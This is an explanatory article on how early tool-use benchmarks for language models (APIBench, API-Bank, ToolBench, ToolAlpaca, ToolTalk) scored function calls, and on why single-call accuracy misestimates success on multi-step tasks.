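# The single-call assumption in early tool-use benchmarks and what it concealed

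## What a tool-use benchmark asks of a model

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up a calendar entry, book a flight or send a message, it has to use other software. Researchers call this tool use or function calling. A tool-use benchmark measures how well a model does this, using a fixed set of tasks and a method of marking them. Researchers published many such benchmarks in 2023, and a good number of them relied on the single-call assumption, which is that one can test tool use by giving a model one request and checking whether it writes the one correct call.

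Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used ranking of models in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. They found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing circumstances and long chains of reasoning remained open challenges. How well a single-call score predicts performance on these harder tasks depends on how the test is built.

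### How a model uses a tool

The developer of an application first describes the available functions to the model. Each description has a name, a sentence or two on what the function does, and a schema, which lists the arguments the function takes and the type of each. A calendar application might describe a function named `update_event`, which changes the start of an event and takes two arguments: `event_id`, a whole number, and `start`, a date and time. The model receives this description and none of the code behind it. When a user's request calls for the function, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in the arguments:

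`update_event(event_id=418, start="2026-06-12T19:30")`

Writing this line does not change anyone's calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, which then goes back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the request and the list of tools, receives a tool call, executes it, sends the output back, and receives a final response "or more tool calls". In practice, much of the work happens in those further calls, because the cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps calling tools. A single-call test in its purest form stops after the model has written its first call, before any code runs.

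A tool call may return an error. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Its specification distinguishes faults in the structure of a request, which a model can rarely fix, from errors during execution, such as a date in the wrong format. It recommends that applications pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather lookup that fails because the call lacks a location. Claude, the company's model, typically retries two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user.

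### The parts of a benchmark

A tool-use benchmark has a request, a set of available tools, an environment for the calls to act on, a reference answer, and a scorer that decides whether an attempt counts as correct. Each part limits what a researcher can observe.

A request that contains every detail the task needs can't test whether the model would have asked for a missing one. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) leaves details out on purpose. One of its dialogues opens with a user who has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The request omits the sport, city, team and month, which a second language model, playing the user, supplies when the model under test asks.

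The tools a benchmark offers matter in a similar way. A model given only one function cannot pick the wrong one, and OpenAI advises developers to offer fewer than about 20 at the start of a turn for the sake of accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) judged that the descriptions of hundreds of tools would not fit into a model's input, so *API-Bank* makes the model search for a suitable tool before calling it. A benchmark can also withhold a tool that the task requires. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) does this to test whether a model recognizes that it cannot finish the task or makes up an argument and carries on.

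A benchmark may have no environment, in which case the call is graded only as text. The environment may also be a service that only answers queries, such as a weather service, or it may store data, such as database entries and settings, that calls can read and change. This stored data is the environment state, and a benchmark is stateful if its environment keeps the effects of earlier calls during a task. A read call only looks something up, while a write call changes the environment state. The two look alike as text, so a benchmark with no environment can distinguish them only if someone labels them by hand.

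A scorer needs a reference answer to compare with. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes three generations of scorers. The earliest compare the abstract syntax tree of the model's call with that of a reference call. A syntax tree breaks a line of code into its parts, here the function name and each argument, so differences in spacing do not count as mistakes. The next generation executes the call. The most recent uses end-state scoring, which compares the state that a whole sequence of calls leaves behind with the state it should have left. Both tau-bench, a 2024 test with simulated retail and airline customers, and AppWorld, a 2024 test built on nine simulated applications, grade the contents of a database in this way.

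Matching text is easy and needs no environment, but it fails a model that reaches the right result by a legitimate route the test's designer did not think of. End-state scoring accepts any route but records little about the one taken. It does catch a failure that a reader of the conversation could easily miss. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a model tells a customer that it has booked the flight, and success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic adds that a test of an "agent" measures the model together with the program that runs its calls and returns the results. The same model may therefore score differently when that program changes.

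### A worked example: moving dinner with Ana

Suppose a user writes, "Move my dinner with Ana to Friday and tell her." The assistant has tools for the date, calendar, contacts and messages. A competent attempt might go as follows, with one mistake.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Type of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_date()` | Tuesday 9 June 2026 | Read |
| 2 | `find_events(query="dinner Ana")` | Event 418, Wednesday 10 June, 19:30, guest Ana Ruiz | Read |
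| 3 | `update_event(event_id=418, start="2026-06-12")` | Error: `start` needs a time as well as a date | Write, but it fails and changes nothing |
| 4 | `update_event(event_id=418, start="2026-06-12T19:30")` | Event 418 updated | Write; a further update can reverse it |
| 5 | `find_contacts(name="Ana")` | Ana Costa (contact 12), Ana Ruiz (contact 27) | Read |
| 6 | `send_message(contact_id=27, text="Dinner is now on Friday at 7:30.")` | Sent | Write; the user cannot unsend it |

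Five of these six calls carry out the task, and the other is the failed attempt at step 3. Most of them depend on an earlier result. The model needs step 1 to work out which date "Friday" means and step 2 to get the event number. To pick the right Ana, it has to compare the guest's name from step 2 with the two entries from step 5. The order also matters. If the model sends the message first and then fails to update the calendar, Ana plans for Friday while the user's calendar still has dinner on Wednesday.

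The two successful write calls also differ when the model repeats them, because a second step 4 leaves the calendar unchanged but a second step 6 sends Ana another message. Programmers call an operation idempotent when repeating it has no further effect. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets developers mark tools as idempotent, read-only, destructive, or able to reach outside a closed system. Kovalenko and Redchych class a write call as destructive if it reaches a third party or cannot be undone, which includes sending a message. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and read literally, this makes a sent message additive, so the warning would have to come from the mark for outside reach. Under either label, if the message went to Ana Costa, the model cannot take it back with a later call.

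The example is invented, but its obstacles are ordinary. In one task from Lu and colleagues, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The first attempt produces a connection error, and the model has to turn the service on and send the message again. In another of their examples, the model has to convert "this Friday" into a calendar date, which it cannot do reliably without knowing today's date.

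A single-call test of the dinner example could not use the user's original request, which gives neither the event number nor the date. The test would instead give the model a rewritten request, perhaps "Move event 418 to 19:30 on Friday 12 June 2026", and a description of `update_event`. The model would pass if it wrote the call from step 4, which the test stores as the reference answer.

Rewriting the task for a single call makes steps 1 and 2 unnecessary. Steps 5 and 6 are either dropped or turned into separate test items with the contact number filled in. At step 3, a model that leaves out the time fails the item, although in real use it would have read the error message and corrected the mistake in its next call. The single-call version can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is, and readers can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

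### Three meanings of "single-call"

People who call a benchmark "single-call" may be referring to any of three properties: each task needs only one call, the model writes its calls without seeing results, or the user sends only one message, containing all the information. The rewritten dinner item has all three. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that also has all three, and states that "we only consider one API call". An API is the interface through which one program calls another. But a suite can have one of these properties without the other two.

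A test can require many calls without showing the model any of their results. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) defines a "single-step" setting, which is open-loop because the model writes the whole sequence of calls before anything comes back. In its "multi-step" setting, the model receives an observation after each stretch of calls and uses it to write the next. An open-loop version of the dinner example could require both the calendar change and the message, but the request would have to include the event number and the contact number, because the model couldn't look them up and read the answers. The model also couldn't respond to errors.

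A test can also give the model the result of every call but include only one message from the user. ToolBench, a 2023 suite with more than 16,000 APIs (not the benchmark of the same name by Xu and colleagues), gives the model one instruction and then lets it make repeated calls. Gholami and colleagues point out that these tool steps are not further user turns. In such a test, the model could look up event 418 by itself but could not ask whether the user wants to keep dinner at 7:30, because nobody is there to reply.

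A conversation can also have several user messages that each take only one call. Li and colleagues interviewed more than 500 prospective users and noticed that some would rather break a complicated request into a series of simple queries, in which case the user does the planning.

A task that needs only one call can still be closed-loop. If the environment returns an error and the model may try again, the task gives some evidence about how the model handles failure. Lu and colleagues accordingly label the number of calls and the number of user turns separately in their scenarios. They also warn that their "multiple tool call" category differs from the similarly named category on the Berkeley leaderboard, which is more about placing the right tool among distracting ones. Category names are therefore a poor guide, and anyone interpreting a score has to find out how many calls the task needed,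 what came back to the model, and whether a user could answer.

### What critics say the single-call tests hid

Lu and colleagues objected in 2024 that earlier benchmarks used services that keep no state, relied on a single user prompt, or replayed a conversation written in advance. Not all of these objections apply to every 2023 suite. The scorer in *API-Bank*, for instance, already checked whether the model's call made the same database queries or changes as the reference call. The broader criticism is that the single-call assumption concealed four things.

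The dinner takes at least five correct calls, so errors compound, and a score for individual calls does not show how often a model gets all of them right in one attempt.

Tool calls act on the state of an environment. Matching the text of a call doesn't establish whether the call changed the right record, or whether it could have worked at all given the settings and entries already there.

Models have to recover from failures. A test that ends with the first call does not show whether a model that meets an error at step 3 will correct the call, repeat it unchanged or give up.

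Some actions are irreversible. A scorer that gives zero for both a mistaken calendar search and a message sent to the wrong Ana treats the two errors as equally serious, even though the user can ignore the search but has to explain the message.

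## Finding out what the 2023 benchmarks scored

Whether a benchmark hid these problems depends on its design, and the best source on that is the paper that introduced it. Summaries in other papers are less reliable. For example, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares its own suite with four others in a table that has a cross for API-Bank under tool search, although one of API-Bank's three levels tests tool search.

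1. How many calls does a task need? A table of statistics usually has the answer, but the unit varies. Some papers count calls per conversation and others per user message. Some count the calls a model happened to make, which may differ from the number the task requires.
2. Does a program execute the model's calls? Researchers may run calls while building a dataset and then grade the model's own calls as text, so the answer has to come from the description of the evaluation.
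3. Does the environment keep the effects of earlier calls? A database that the designers reset between tasks is a good sign.
4. Does the model see the results of its calls? The prompts, which are often in an appendix, usually settle this. If a prompt includes an earlier part of the conversation, it matters whether the model under test or the designers wrote that part.
5. What does the scorer compare? It may look at the text of a call, the value the call returns, the contents of a database or the final answer. The judge may be a program or another language model.

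Four suites from 2023 give quite different answers.

### APIBench

Patil and colleagues released APIBench in May 2023 with Gorilla, a model they had trained to write API calls. Each call in APIBench is a line of code that loads a ready-made machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, from one of three public collections. The benchmark covers 1,645 calls: 94 from TorchHub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face. For each call, the researchers gave GPT-4 the documentation and three sample requests and had it write ten requests, telling it not to name the API or hint at it. They wrote only 18 samples by hand.

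Published figures for the size of the suite differ. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) gives 16,450, which is ten requests for each of 1,645 calls. Qin and colleagues list 17,002, and Patil and colleagues, who released the suite, mention more than 11,000 pairs of requests and calls.

Each request has one reference call, and the researchers state that they consider only one API call. They had a system that could execute the calls, but wrote that it was "not a focus of this paper". The benchmark therefore has no environment and keeps no state, and the model gets no result back.

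The scorer compares syntax trees. Suppose the reference call loads DenseNet-121, an image classifier, and the model writes:

`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`

The scorer turns this line into a tree with the function name, `torch.hub.load`, at the root and the collection to load from, the name of the classifier and the setting `pretrained` below it. It then looks for a dataset entry with a matching tree. For each API, the researchers had listed the arguments that must match, which here are the collection and the classifier. The function name and both arguments match the entry for DenseNet-121, so the call counts as correct. The scorer skips `pretrained=True` because Python treats that argument as optional.

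The skipped argument matters to the user because, with `pretrained=False`, the same line loads a network with random weights, which can't recognize anything, yet it would get the same mark. The scorer also ignores the code around the call, so a program that loads the right classifier but then fails to open the user's image still passes. A match doesn't show that the line would run, either, since the computer might be missing the necessary library, for example.

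The tree match is good at separating two kinds of mistake. If a model's call matches no entry in the dataset, the researchers count it as a hallucination, meaning an invented API. If it matches a real entry that doesn't suit the request, they count it as an ordinary error. This works only when the dataset is complete. APIBench included only 925 of the roughly 200,000 models on Hugging Face, so a tested model could easily name a real one that was missing from the dataset. For Hugging Face, the researchers therefore checked only whether an answer named the right domain, except when testing Gorilla. As a result, they scored Gorilla more strictly than GPT-4 on this collection.

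The same model's score can also differ between papers. With the correct documentation in the prompt, Gorilla scored 67.20% on TorchHub in the original paper and 93.01% when Qin and colleagues ran it with what they describe as the official metric. Both papers report 94.16% on TensorFlow Hub. Comparisons between models on APIBench are therefore more reliable when the scores come from the same paper.

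### API-Bank

Li and colleagues wrote 73 working APIs for tasks such as setting alarms, booking hotels and controlling a smart home. Many of them read or change a database. A program resets the databases at the start of each dialogue and keeps any changes until the dialogue ends. If one call adds a reminder and another modifies it, a later query returns the modified version. Calls that involve personal data also need a token, which the model gets by asking for the user's name and password and calling `GetUserToken`. Adding a reminder therefore takes two calls, and the second uses the result of the first.

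The scorer executes the model's call and compares it with the reference call using rules specific to each API. For the tool that sets an alarm, the time has to match exactly. For the tool that searches for other tools, any keywords that find the right tool count as correct. These rules are more lenient than text matching where several answers are equally good, and stricter where a small difference would matter to the user. The researchers grade the model's reply to the user separately, by how much its wording overlaps with a reference reply.

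The suite has 314 dialogues. In 214 of them, the class named "Call", the model gets the descriptions of the tools it needs. In the other 100 it must search for its tools, and in some of these it must also plan a series of calls. Li and colleagues count 363 turns that need a single call and 122 that need several, so three quarters of the turns are single-call.

That proportion understates how many calls a dialogue contains. An earlier version of the paper reports 399 calls in the 214 plain dialogues, or nearly two each. The model under test writes each call separately, from a prompt that replays the conversation up to that point. A model that gets the login wrong still has the right token in the history when it has to add the reminder, so the login mistake affects its score on only one item. In the planning class, by contrast, the prompt tells the model to stop after each call and wait for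 the result.

The single-call format also contributed to GPT-4's errors, 17.86% of which were calls that the scorer could not parse. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4 sometimes made several calls at once, which the prompt did not allow. In many applications, making several calls at once would be a sensible way to save time.

On the plain class alone, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look nearly equal, with 59.40% and 63.66% of the calls right. In the planning class, GPT-3.5 got 22.00% right and GPT-4 got 70.00%. The planning class is much smaller, so its percentages are less certain, but a 48-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

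Later researchers have used API-Bank in ways that bring it closer to a pure single-call test. *API-BLEND* (2024), a collection of tool-use datasets, divides each dialogue into several test examples. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) still uses API-Bank, which it describes as "predominantly single-call", and reports both the suite's own functional check and an exact match of the API's name and arguments. A score labelled "API-Bank" may thus come from either scorer, and the five questions apply as much to a paper that reports a score as to the one that introduced the suite.

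### ToolBench and its model judge

Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer web services, and kept the 16,464 that worked, answered quickly and returned something useful. ChatGPT then wrote requests for various combinations of these APIs. RapidAPI bundles related APIs into tools. When ChatGPT wrote requests about a single tool, its instructions included the sentence "A query that only uses one API call will not be accepted." For the other requests, it had to combine several tools. One sample request was for cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten, and for a hotel in Houston to celebrate its birth.

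The model under test calls the live services repeatedly, and a program shortens long responses before the model reads them. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or gives up. The user sends only one message, because ChatGPT was told to put every necessary detail into the request. Lu and colleagues class the services as stateless, so the order of the calls can affect what information the model has but not the environment.

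ToolBench has no reference answers. Its scorer, ToolEval, uses ChatGPT to judge from the whole attempt whether it passes, and takes the majority of at least four verdicts. The researchers had people judge attempts at 300 test instructions for each of several methods, and ToolEval agreed with them on whether an attempt passed 87.1% of the time. ToolEval also chooses the better of two attempts, and it agreed with people on that choice 80.3% of the time.

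On those figures, roughly one pass verdict in eight differs from a human's. The errors may cancel out in an average, but not necessarily equally for every model. Qin and colleagues report pass rates of 66.7% for ToolLLaMA, a model they trained on this data, and 64.8% for ChatGPT. That two-point gap is too small to rank the models with a judge of this accuracy. Lu and colleagues similarly complain that relying on a language model as the only judge raises questions about reliability and about what a score means.

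A pass also doesn't always mean that the user got what they asked for. A model passes if it gives up after trying all the APIs and getting nothing helpful. A refusal passes too if the judge considers the request impossible, perhaps because it contains an invalid email address. These rules are reasonable, since a model shouldn't lose marks because a web service is down, but they mean that a pass rate of 66.7% can't be read as the share of requests the model fulfilled.

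### ToolAlpaca

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) generated its training examples almost entirely with language models. One model played the user, another the assistant and a third the tools, making up a plausible response to each call from the tool's documentation. Of the 3,938 examples, 2,512 contain one call and 1,426 contain several. The researchers discarded any example with more than five steps.

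Tang and colleagues' test set is small, with 100 tasks on simulated tools and 114 on real services. GPT-4 compares the model's actions and final response with an answer that a person prepared, and both have to be right. On the simulated tools, people also did the marking. GPT-4 passed 60% of attempts by the smaller of the two trained models and 70% by the larger, while the human markers passed 73% and 75%. Tang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a suitable judge. It ranked the two models in the same order as the human markers, but put them 10 points apart rather than 2.

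### The answers side by side

| Suite | Calls per task | Executes the model's calls? | Keeps state? | Shows the model its own results? | What the scorer compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench | One | No | No environment | No | The call's syntax tree with entries in the dataset |
| API-Bank | One in 363 turns, several in 122 | Yes | Yes, within a dialogue | Only in the planning class; elsewhere the model continues a reference conversation | The call's result and database effects with those of the reference call |
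| ToolBench (Qin and colleagues) | Several, by design | Yes, on live web services | No | Yes | No reference; ChatGPT judges the attempt by written rules |
| ToolAlpaca | One in 2,512 training examples, several in 1,426 | Real services for 114 test tasks; a language model makes up the results for 100 | No database for the simulated tools | Yes | Actions and final response with a human-prepared answer, judged by GPT-4 |

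### Why the published counts disagree

Two papers give averages that seem to show how many calls these suites involve. Qin and colleagues list the average number of "reasoning traces", and Lu and colleagues list the average number of tool calls. The last column of the table below comes from the suites' own statistics.

| Suite | Reasoning traces (Qin and colleagues) | Tool calls (Lu and colleagues) | From the suite's own statistics |
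|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench | 1.0 | Not listed | 1 call per request |
| ToolAlpaca | 1.0 | Not listed | 1.66 steps per example |
| API-Bank | 2.1 | 2.04 | 2.4 calls per dialogue |
| ToolBench | 4.0 | 1.46 | 3.7 calls per training example |

The figures for API-Bank are close, but they come from different sets of dialogues. Qin and colleagues used an early version of the suite, which had 568 calls in 274 dialogues, or 2.1 calls per dialogue. Lu and colleagues left out the planning class, where long tasks are most likely. The finished suite has 753 calls in 314 dialogues, or 2.4 per dialogue.

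The two figures for ToolBench differ widely, and neither is the number of calls that the test tasks require. The 4.0 comes from training examples, in which ChatGPT found a successful series of calls. The 1.46 comes from ToolLLaMA's attempts, which Lu and colleagues examined. This second figure falls when a model gives up early, or answers after one call when it should have made three, even though the tasks are no simpler.

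ChatGPT had instructions to write only requests that need several calls, yet ToolLLaMA averaged 1.46 calls per attempt. If every attempt contained at least one call, at least 54% contained exactly one. Either many of the requests needed fewer calls than their designers intended, or ToolLLaMA often stopped before finishing. The average may also be too low. Lu and colleagues report 7.53 messages per attempt, but a request, 1.46 calls with their results and a final answer add up to only about five.

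Reasoning traces also differ from calls. Qin and colleagues count 469,585 calls in 126,486 training examples, which is 3.7 calls per example, compared with 4.0 traces. For the separate ToolBench by Xu and colleagues, the same table shows 5.9 traces but 1.4 calls per example. ToolAlpaca's figure of 1.0 traces is the hardest to explain, because more than a third of its examples contain several calls and the table has a tick for it under "multi-step reasoning".

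Labels such as "multi-call" vary for similar reasons. Qin and colleagues ask whether a suite is "multi-tool", but they define a tool as a bundle of APIs, so a task can need five calls and still involve only one tool. By this standard they mark API-Bank as not multi-tool, although one of its examples asks the model to plan a week in Beijing and book the flights, tickets and hotels. Li and colleagues advertise that API-Bank includes cases with several calls in one turn, while Popescu and colleagues call it predominantly single-call. Both descriptions are accurate, since 122 turns have several calls and the other 363 have one.

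The comparison tables are also meant to show what is new about each paper's own suite. Lu and colleagues leave the multi-tool question out of their table. They compare, among other things, whether each suite is conversational and whether it is interactive, and API-Bank and ToolEval are opposites on these two points. API-Bank has conversations but replays them, while ToolEval lets the model respond to real results but gives it only one message from the user. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader's idea of which suite was more realistic would depend on which of the two tables they had read.

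### Why designers settled for one call

The designers had good reasons for keeping their tests simple. One is that many requests have more than one right answer. Patil and colleagues point out that over 40 of the available models can classify an image, and that the DenseNet family alone comes in four versions. Running the code would not easily show whether the model had chosen an equivalent of the reference, but with only one call to consider, Patil and colleagues could look it up in their dataset. The problem grows with the length of the task. Qin and colleagues write that a single instruction can have infinitely many solution paths, so they used a language model as the judge. Human experts often disagreed about which of two attempts was better, which suggests that judging them was difficult even for people.

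Web services also change, so a benchmark that calls them may give the same model a different score next month. Two models are comparable only if they are tested on the same versions of the services. Comparing the text of a call with a reference answer avoids this problem, because the same call always gets the same mark. Qin and colleagues accepted the instability for the sake of realism, and they cite it as one reason for not having fixed reference answers.

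The work needed to build a benchmark also mattered. APIBench needed only 18 handwritten samples to produce thousands of test items. For API-Bank, Li and colleagues hired four annotators at $15 an hour and, in the early version, discarded about half of the dialogues ChatGPT had drafted. For ToolSandbox in 2024, two experts wrote and checked 1,032 scenarios, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the events that must occur during a scenario takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions.

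A single call was hard for the models of the time, so there was little point in testing whether they could coordinate six. When GPT-4 had to answer from memory, it invented the API in 36.55% of TorchHub cases and 78.65% of TensorFlow Hub cases. It got only 38.70% of the TorchHub calls right.

This last argument needs qualifying, because much of the difficulty was recalling which APIs exist. When Patil and colleagues put the correct documentation into the prompt, GPT-4's invented calls on TorchHub fell to 0.53% and its accuracy rose to 66.12%. Applications normally give the model descriptions of its tools, so the lower rate of invented calls is more relevant to tool use in practice. A single-call test could still be demanding in other ways. For example, some APIBench requests set a minimum accuracy for the classifier, and GPT-4 met that requirement in only 43.66% of cases without documentation.

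The argument from difficulty has lost most of whatever force it had in 2023. Popescu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 93.0% on the simplest single-call category of the Berkeley leaderboard. The problems of multiple answers, changing services and cost remain.

### How far the criticism holds

The claim that the 2023 suites tested one request with one call is strictly true only of APIBench. It also fits most of ToolAlpaca's training examples and three quarters of API-Bank's turns. It is wrong about ToolBench, which was designed to exclude such requests, although ToolLLaMA's attempts were often short.

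The claim also depends on which tests count as tool-use benchmarks. By 2023, researchers had built interactive environments such as WebShop, WebArena and AgentBench, in which a model takes many steps and responds to what it finds. They presented these as tests of web browsing or of general "agents", and Lu and colleagues still list them separately from function-calling benchmarks. But the separation was never strict, since Xu and colleagues included WebShop among the tasks in their own ToolBench. Researchers in 2023 therefore knew how to test a model over many steps, and the single-call assumption was a habit in one branch of the field.

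The criticism is stronger when it concerns two features together. The dinner task from the previous section needs both an environment that keeps changes and a model that has to continue from the results of its own calls. API-Bank's environment kept changes, but for most items the benchmark replaced the model's history with a correct one. ToolBench made the model continue from its own results, but its services kept no state. Of the four suites, only API-Bank's planning class had both features, and it accounts for at most 100 of the 314 dialogues.

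## Estimating whole-task success from single-call accuracy

A single-call score is the share of separate calls that a model gets right. Most people who look one up want to know how often the model would finish a whole task, such as moving the dinner with Ana. The usual way to estimate this is to raise the score to the power of the number of calls in the task. Several benchmarks publish enough figures to check the estimate, which has been more than 25 percentage points too high in some cases and more than 25 points too low in others.

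### The simple estimate

Suppose a model gets any one call right with probability p, and a task needs n calls, all of which have to be right. If the result of one call has no bearing on the next, the model gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on. For the whole task:

success = p^n

| Single-call accuracy | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
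|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If calls succeed or fail independently, a model with a single-call accuracy of 90% would complete a task that needs five correct calls 59% of the time. Models at 90% and 95% look close in a single-call ranking, but on ten-call tasks they would succeed about 35% and 60% of the time, respectively.

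In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s, which is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. They argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing quickly.

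Raising a number to the tenth power also magnifies any error in it. If a model gets 95 of 100 test items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The estimated success rate on a ten-call task then ranges from about 30% to 80%, so a hundred items are too few to estimate success on long tasks precisely, even if the formula is right.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because their own experiments contradict two assumptions behind it. One is that accuracy is the same at every step and independent of what came before. The other is that the model never corrects itself, so any single error fails the task.

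### Where the estimate goes wrong

If a model gets 90% of calls right at the first attempt and notices and repairs half of its errors, it ends up with 95% right, and its success rate on ten-call tasks rises from 35% to 60%. In general, repairing a share r of errors raises per-call accuracy from p to p + r(1 − p). A test that stops after the first call cannot measure r.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 80% of calls right on the other half. Its single-call score is still 90%. On ten-call tasks, it succeeds every time in the easy half and 11% of the time in the hard half, or 55% overall. The formula gives 35% because it spreads the errors evenly across all tasks, while here they all occur in the hard half. This effect requires difficulty to vary between tasks, not just between calls within a task. If every task had five calls that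 the model always got right and five that it got right 80% of the time, it would succeed 33% of the time, slightly less than the formula predicts.

An error can make the next one more likely, because it stays in the conversation even after the model repairs it. This lowers the success rate only if the model can repair its errors, since otherwise the first error already fails the task. For example, if a model repairs half of its errors and its accuracy on later calls drops from 90% to 80% after the first error, its ten-call success rate is 54%, compared with 60% if its accuracy had stayed at 90%.

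Accuracy may also fall just because the model has more text to keep track of as the task goes on. If it starts at 90% and drops one percentage point with each call, the chance of getting all ten calls right is only 21%.

| Model with a single-call score of 90% | Success on ten calls |
|---|---|
| Errors independent and never repaired | 35% |
| Half of all errors repaired | 60% |
| Half of all errors repaired, but the first error lowers later accuracy to 80% | 54% |
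| Half of the tasks at 100% accuracy, half at 80% | 55% |
| Accuracy falls by one point with each call | 21% |

### Telling the explanations apart

Every row of the table starts from the same single-call score, so that score can't help anyone choose between them. A graph of success against task length can also be misleading. When the earlier model that is perfect on half of its tasks has made nine calls without an error, it is usually working on a task from the easy half. Across all such attempts, it therefore gets the tenth call right 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the model became more accurate as it went along, although its accuracy on each task never changed.

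Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. A curve that seems to show the failure rate declining during a task can come from tasks with different but constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. Measuring the curve more precisely doesn't help distinguish these cases.

Running the same task more than once can help show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard halves, two attempts at the same ten-call task both succeed 51% of the time. If all tasks were equally difficult, with the same 55% success rate, both attempts would succeed only 31% of the time. Zhao's method builds on this comparison, and tau-bench reports a similar figure as pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed.

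Repeated attempts don't show whether accuracy falls with length, because long tasks may contain harder calls. Researchers need versions of the same task at several lengths to test this. They can find out whether errors cause more errors by inserting mistakes into the history and seeing how the model does afterwards. To measure repair, they have to let the model see the result of a failed call and continue. Few benchmarks provide all of this, but some provide enough to rule out the simple estimate.

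### ToolTalk

*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) compared short and long tasks directly. It has 28 working tools for email, calendars, alarms, the weather and similar uses, with databases of invented users. Of its 78 conversations, 28 are "easy", one for each tool, and in these the user and the assistant talk for a few turns before the assistant has to make a single call. The other 50 are "hard" and need at least three calls each. GPT-4 drafted scenarios for the hard conversations, which the researchers then wrote by hand.

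The model passes a conversation if it makes every call in the reference answer and no incorrect action. An action is a write call, such as sending a message or deleting an alarm. An action is incorrect if it runs without an error but matches nothing in the reference. The model can make unnecessary read calls and still pass, because looking up something extra doesn't harm the user.

| Model | Conversations | Success | Recall: reference calls made | Incorrect actions, as a share of all actions |
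|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28 with one call | 85.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28 with one call | 92.8% | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 with three or more | 26.0% | 69.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4 | 50 with three or more | 50.0% | 79.0% | 25.1% |

Based on GPT-4's 92.8% success rate on the easy conversations, the formula predicts 80% success with three calls and 69% with five. The measured rate was 50%, which the formula would predict for about nine calls. The easy set is small enough that GPT-4's true success rate on it could be as low as 77%, and 0.77^3 is 46%, so chance may explain part of the gap. But GPT-4's recall also fell from 96.4% to 79.0%, meaning it got a smaller share of the individual calls right in the longer conversations. A formula with a fixed p cannot predict that drop.

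GPT-4's recall in the hard conversations, 79%, gives a different estimate. For three calls, the predicted success rate is 0.79^3, or 49%, almost exactly the measured rate. But three is the minimum, and if the conversations average five calls, the estimate drops to 31%. GPT-4 also had to avoid incorrect actions to pass, which should have lowered its success rate further. Its errors were therefore probably concentrated in some conversations. GPT-3.5 fits the formula better. Its recall of 69.7% predicts a success rate of 34% for three calls and 24% for four, and it passed 26% of the conversations.

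Like most of API-Bank, ToolTalk replays conversations, but only between user messages. While the model works on one message, it sees the results of its own calls and can make more. When it replies to the user, the program replaces its calls and reply with the reference ones, so a mistake can't carry over to the next message. In live use, a model that had moved the wrong event might then tell Ana the wrong time. It might also notice the mistake and fix it, so replaying conversations also removes some chances of recovery.

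The types of error help explain why the calls became harder. In 32% of the turns GPT-4 failed, it made a call before the user had supplied the details, usually by inventing them. In 42% it planned badly, leaving out a tool or choosing the wrong one. In Farn and Shin's example, a user wants to change the calendar and send a message, but the model only changes the calendar. A single-call version of the dinner task can't reveal this mistake. In the remaining 26% it called the right tool with the wrong arguments, the kind of error that single-call tests are best at finding.

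The rate of incorrect actions rose even more steeply than the failure rate for single calls. About a quarter of GPT-4's actions in the hard conversations did something the user hadn't asked for. GPT-3.5 completed only half as many conversations but had nearly the same rate of incorrect actions, so GPT-4 was no safer by this measure.

ToolTalk came out in 2023, the same year as APIBench. It included tasks that took several calls and tools that changed databases, and it counted harmful actions separately, so the criticism that 2023 benchmarks ignored compounding errors doesn't apply to it.

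### Tasks whose difficulty does not depend on length

The ToolBench suite from Xu and colleagues shows that the number of calls does not determine how hard a task is, although the results in ToolTalk might suggest that it does. ToolBench has eight kinds of task, and two of them, Open Weather and The Cat API, need only one call per request. Home Search needs at least four: the model has to set a location, choose between buying and renting, set one or more criteria such as the price, and run the search. Trip Booking works the same way, with stricter rules on the order of the calls.

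The researchers tested GPT-4 with only the documentation, and again with an improved prompt and three worked examples chosen to resemble each request.

| Task | Calls needed | GPT-4, documentation only | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weather | One | 81.3% | 99.0% |
| The Cat API | One | 97.4% | 98.0% |
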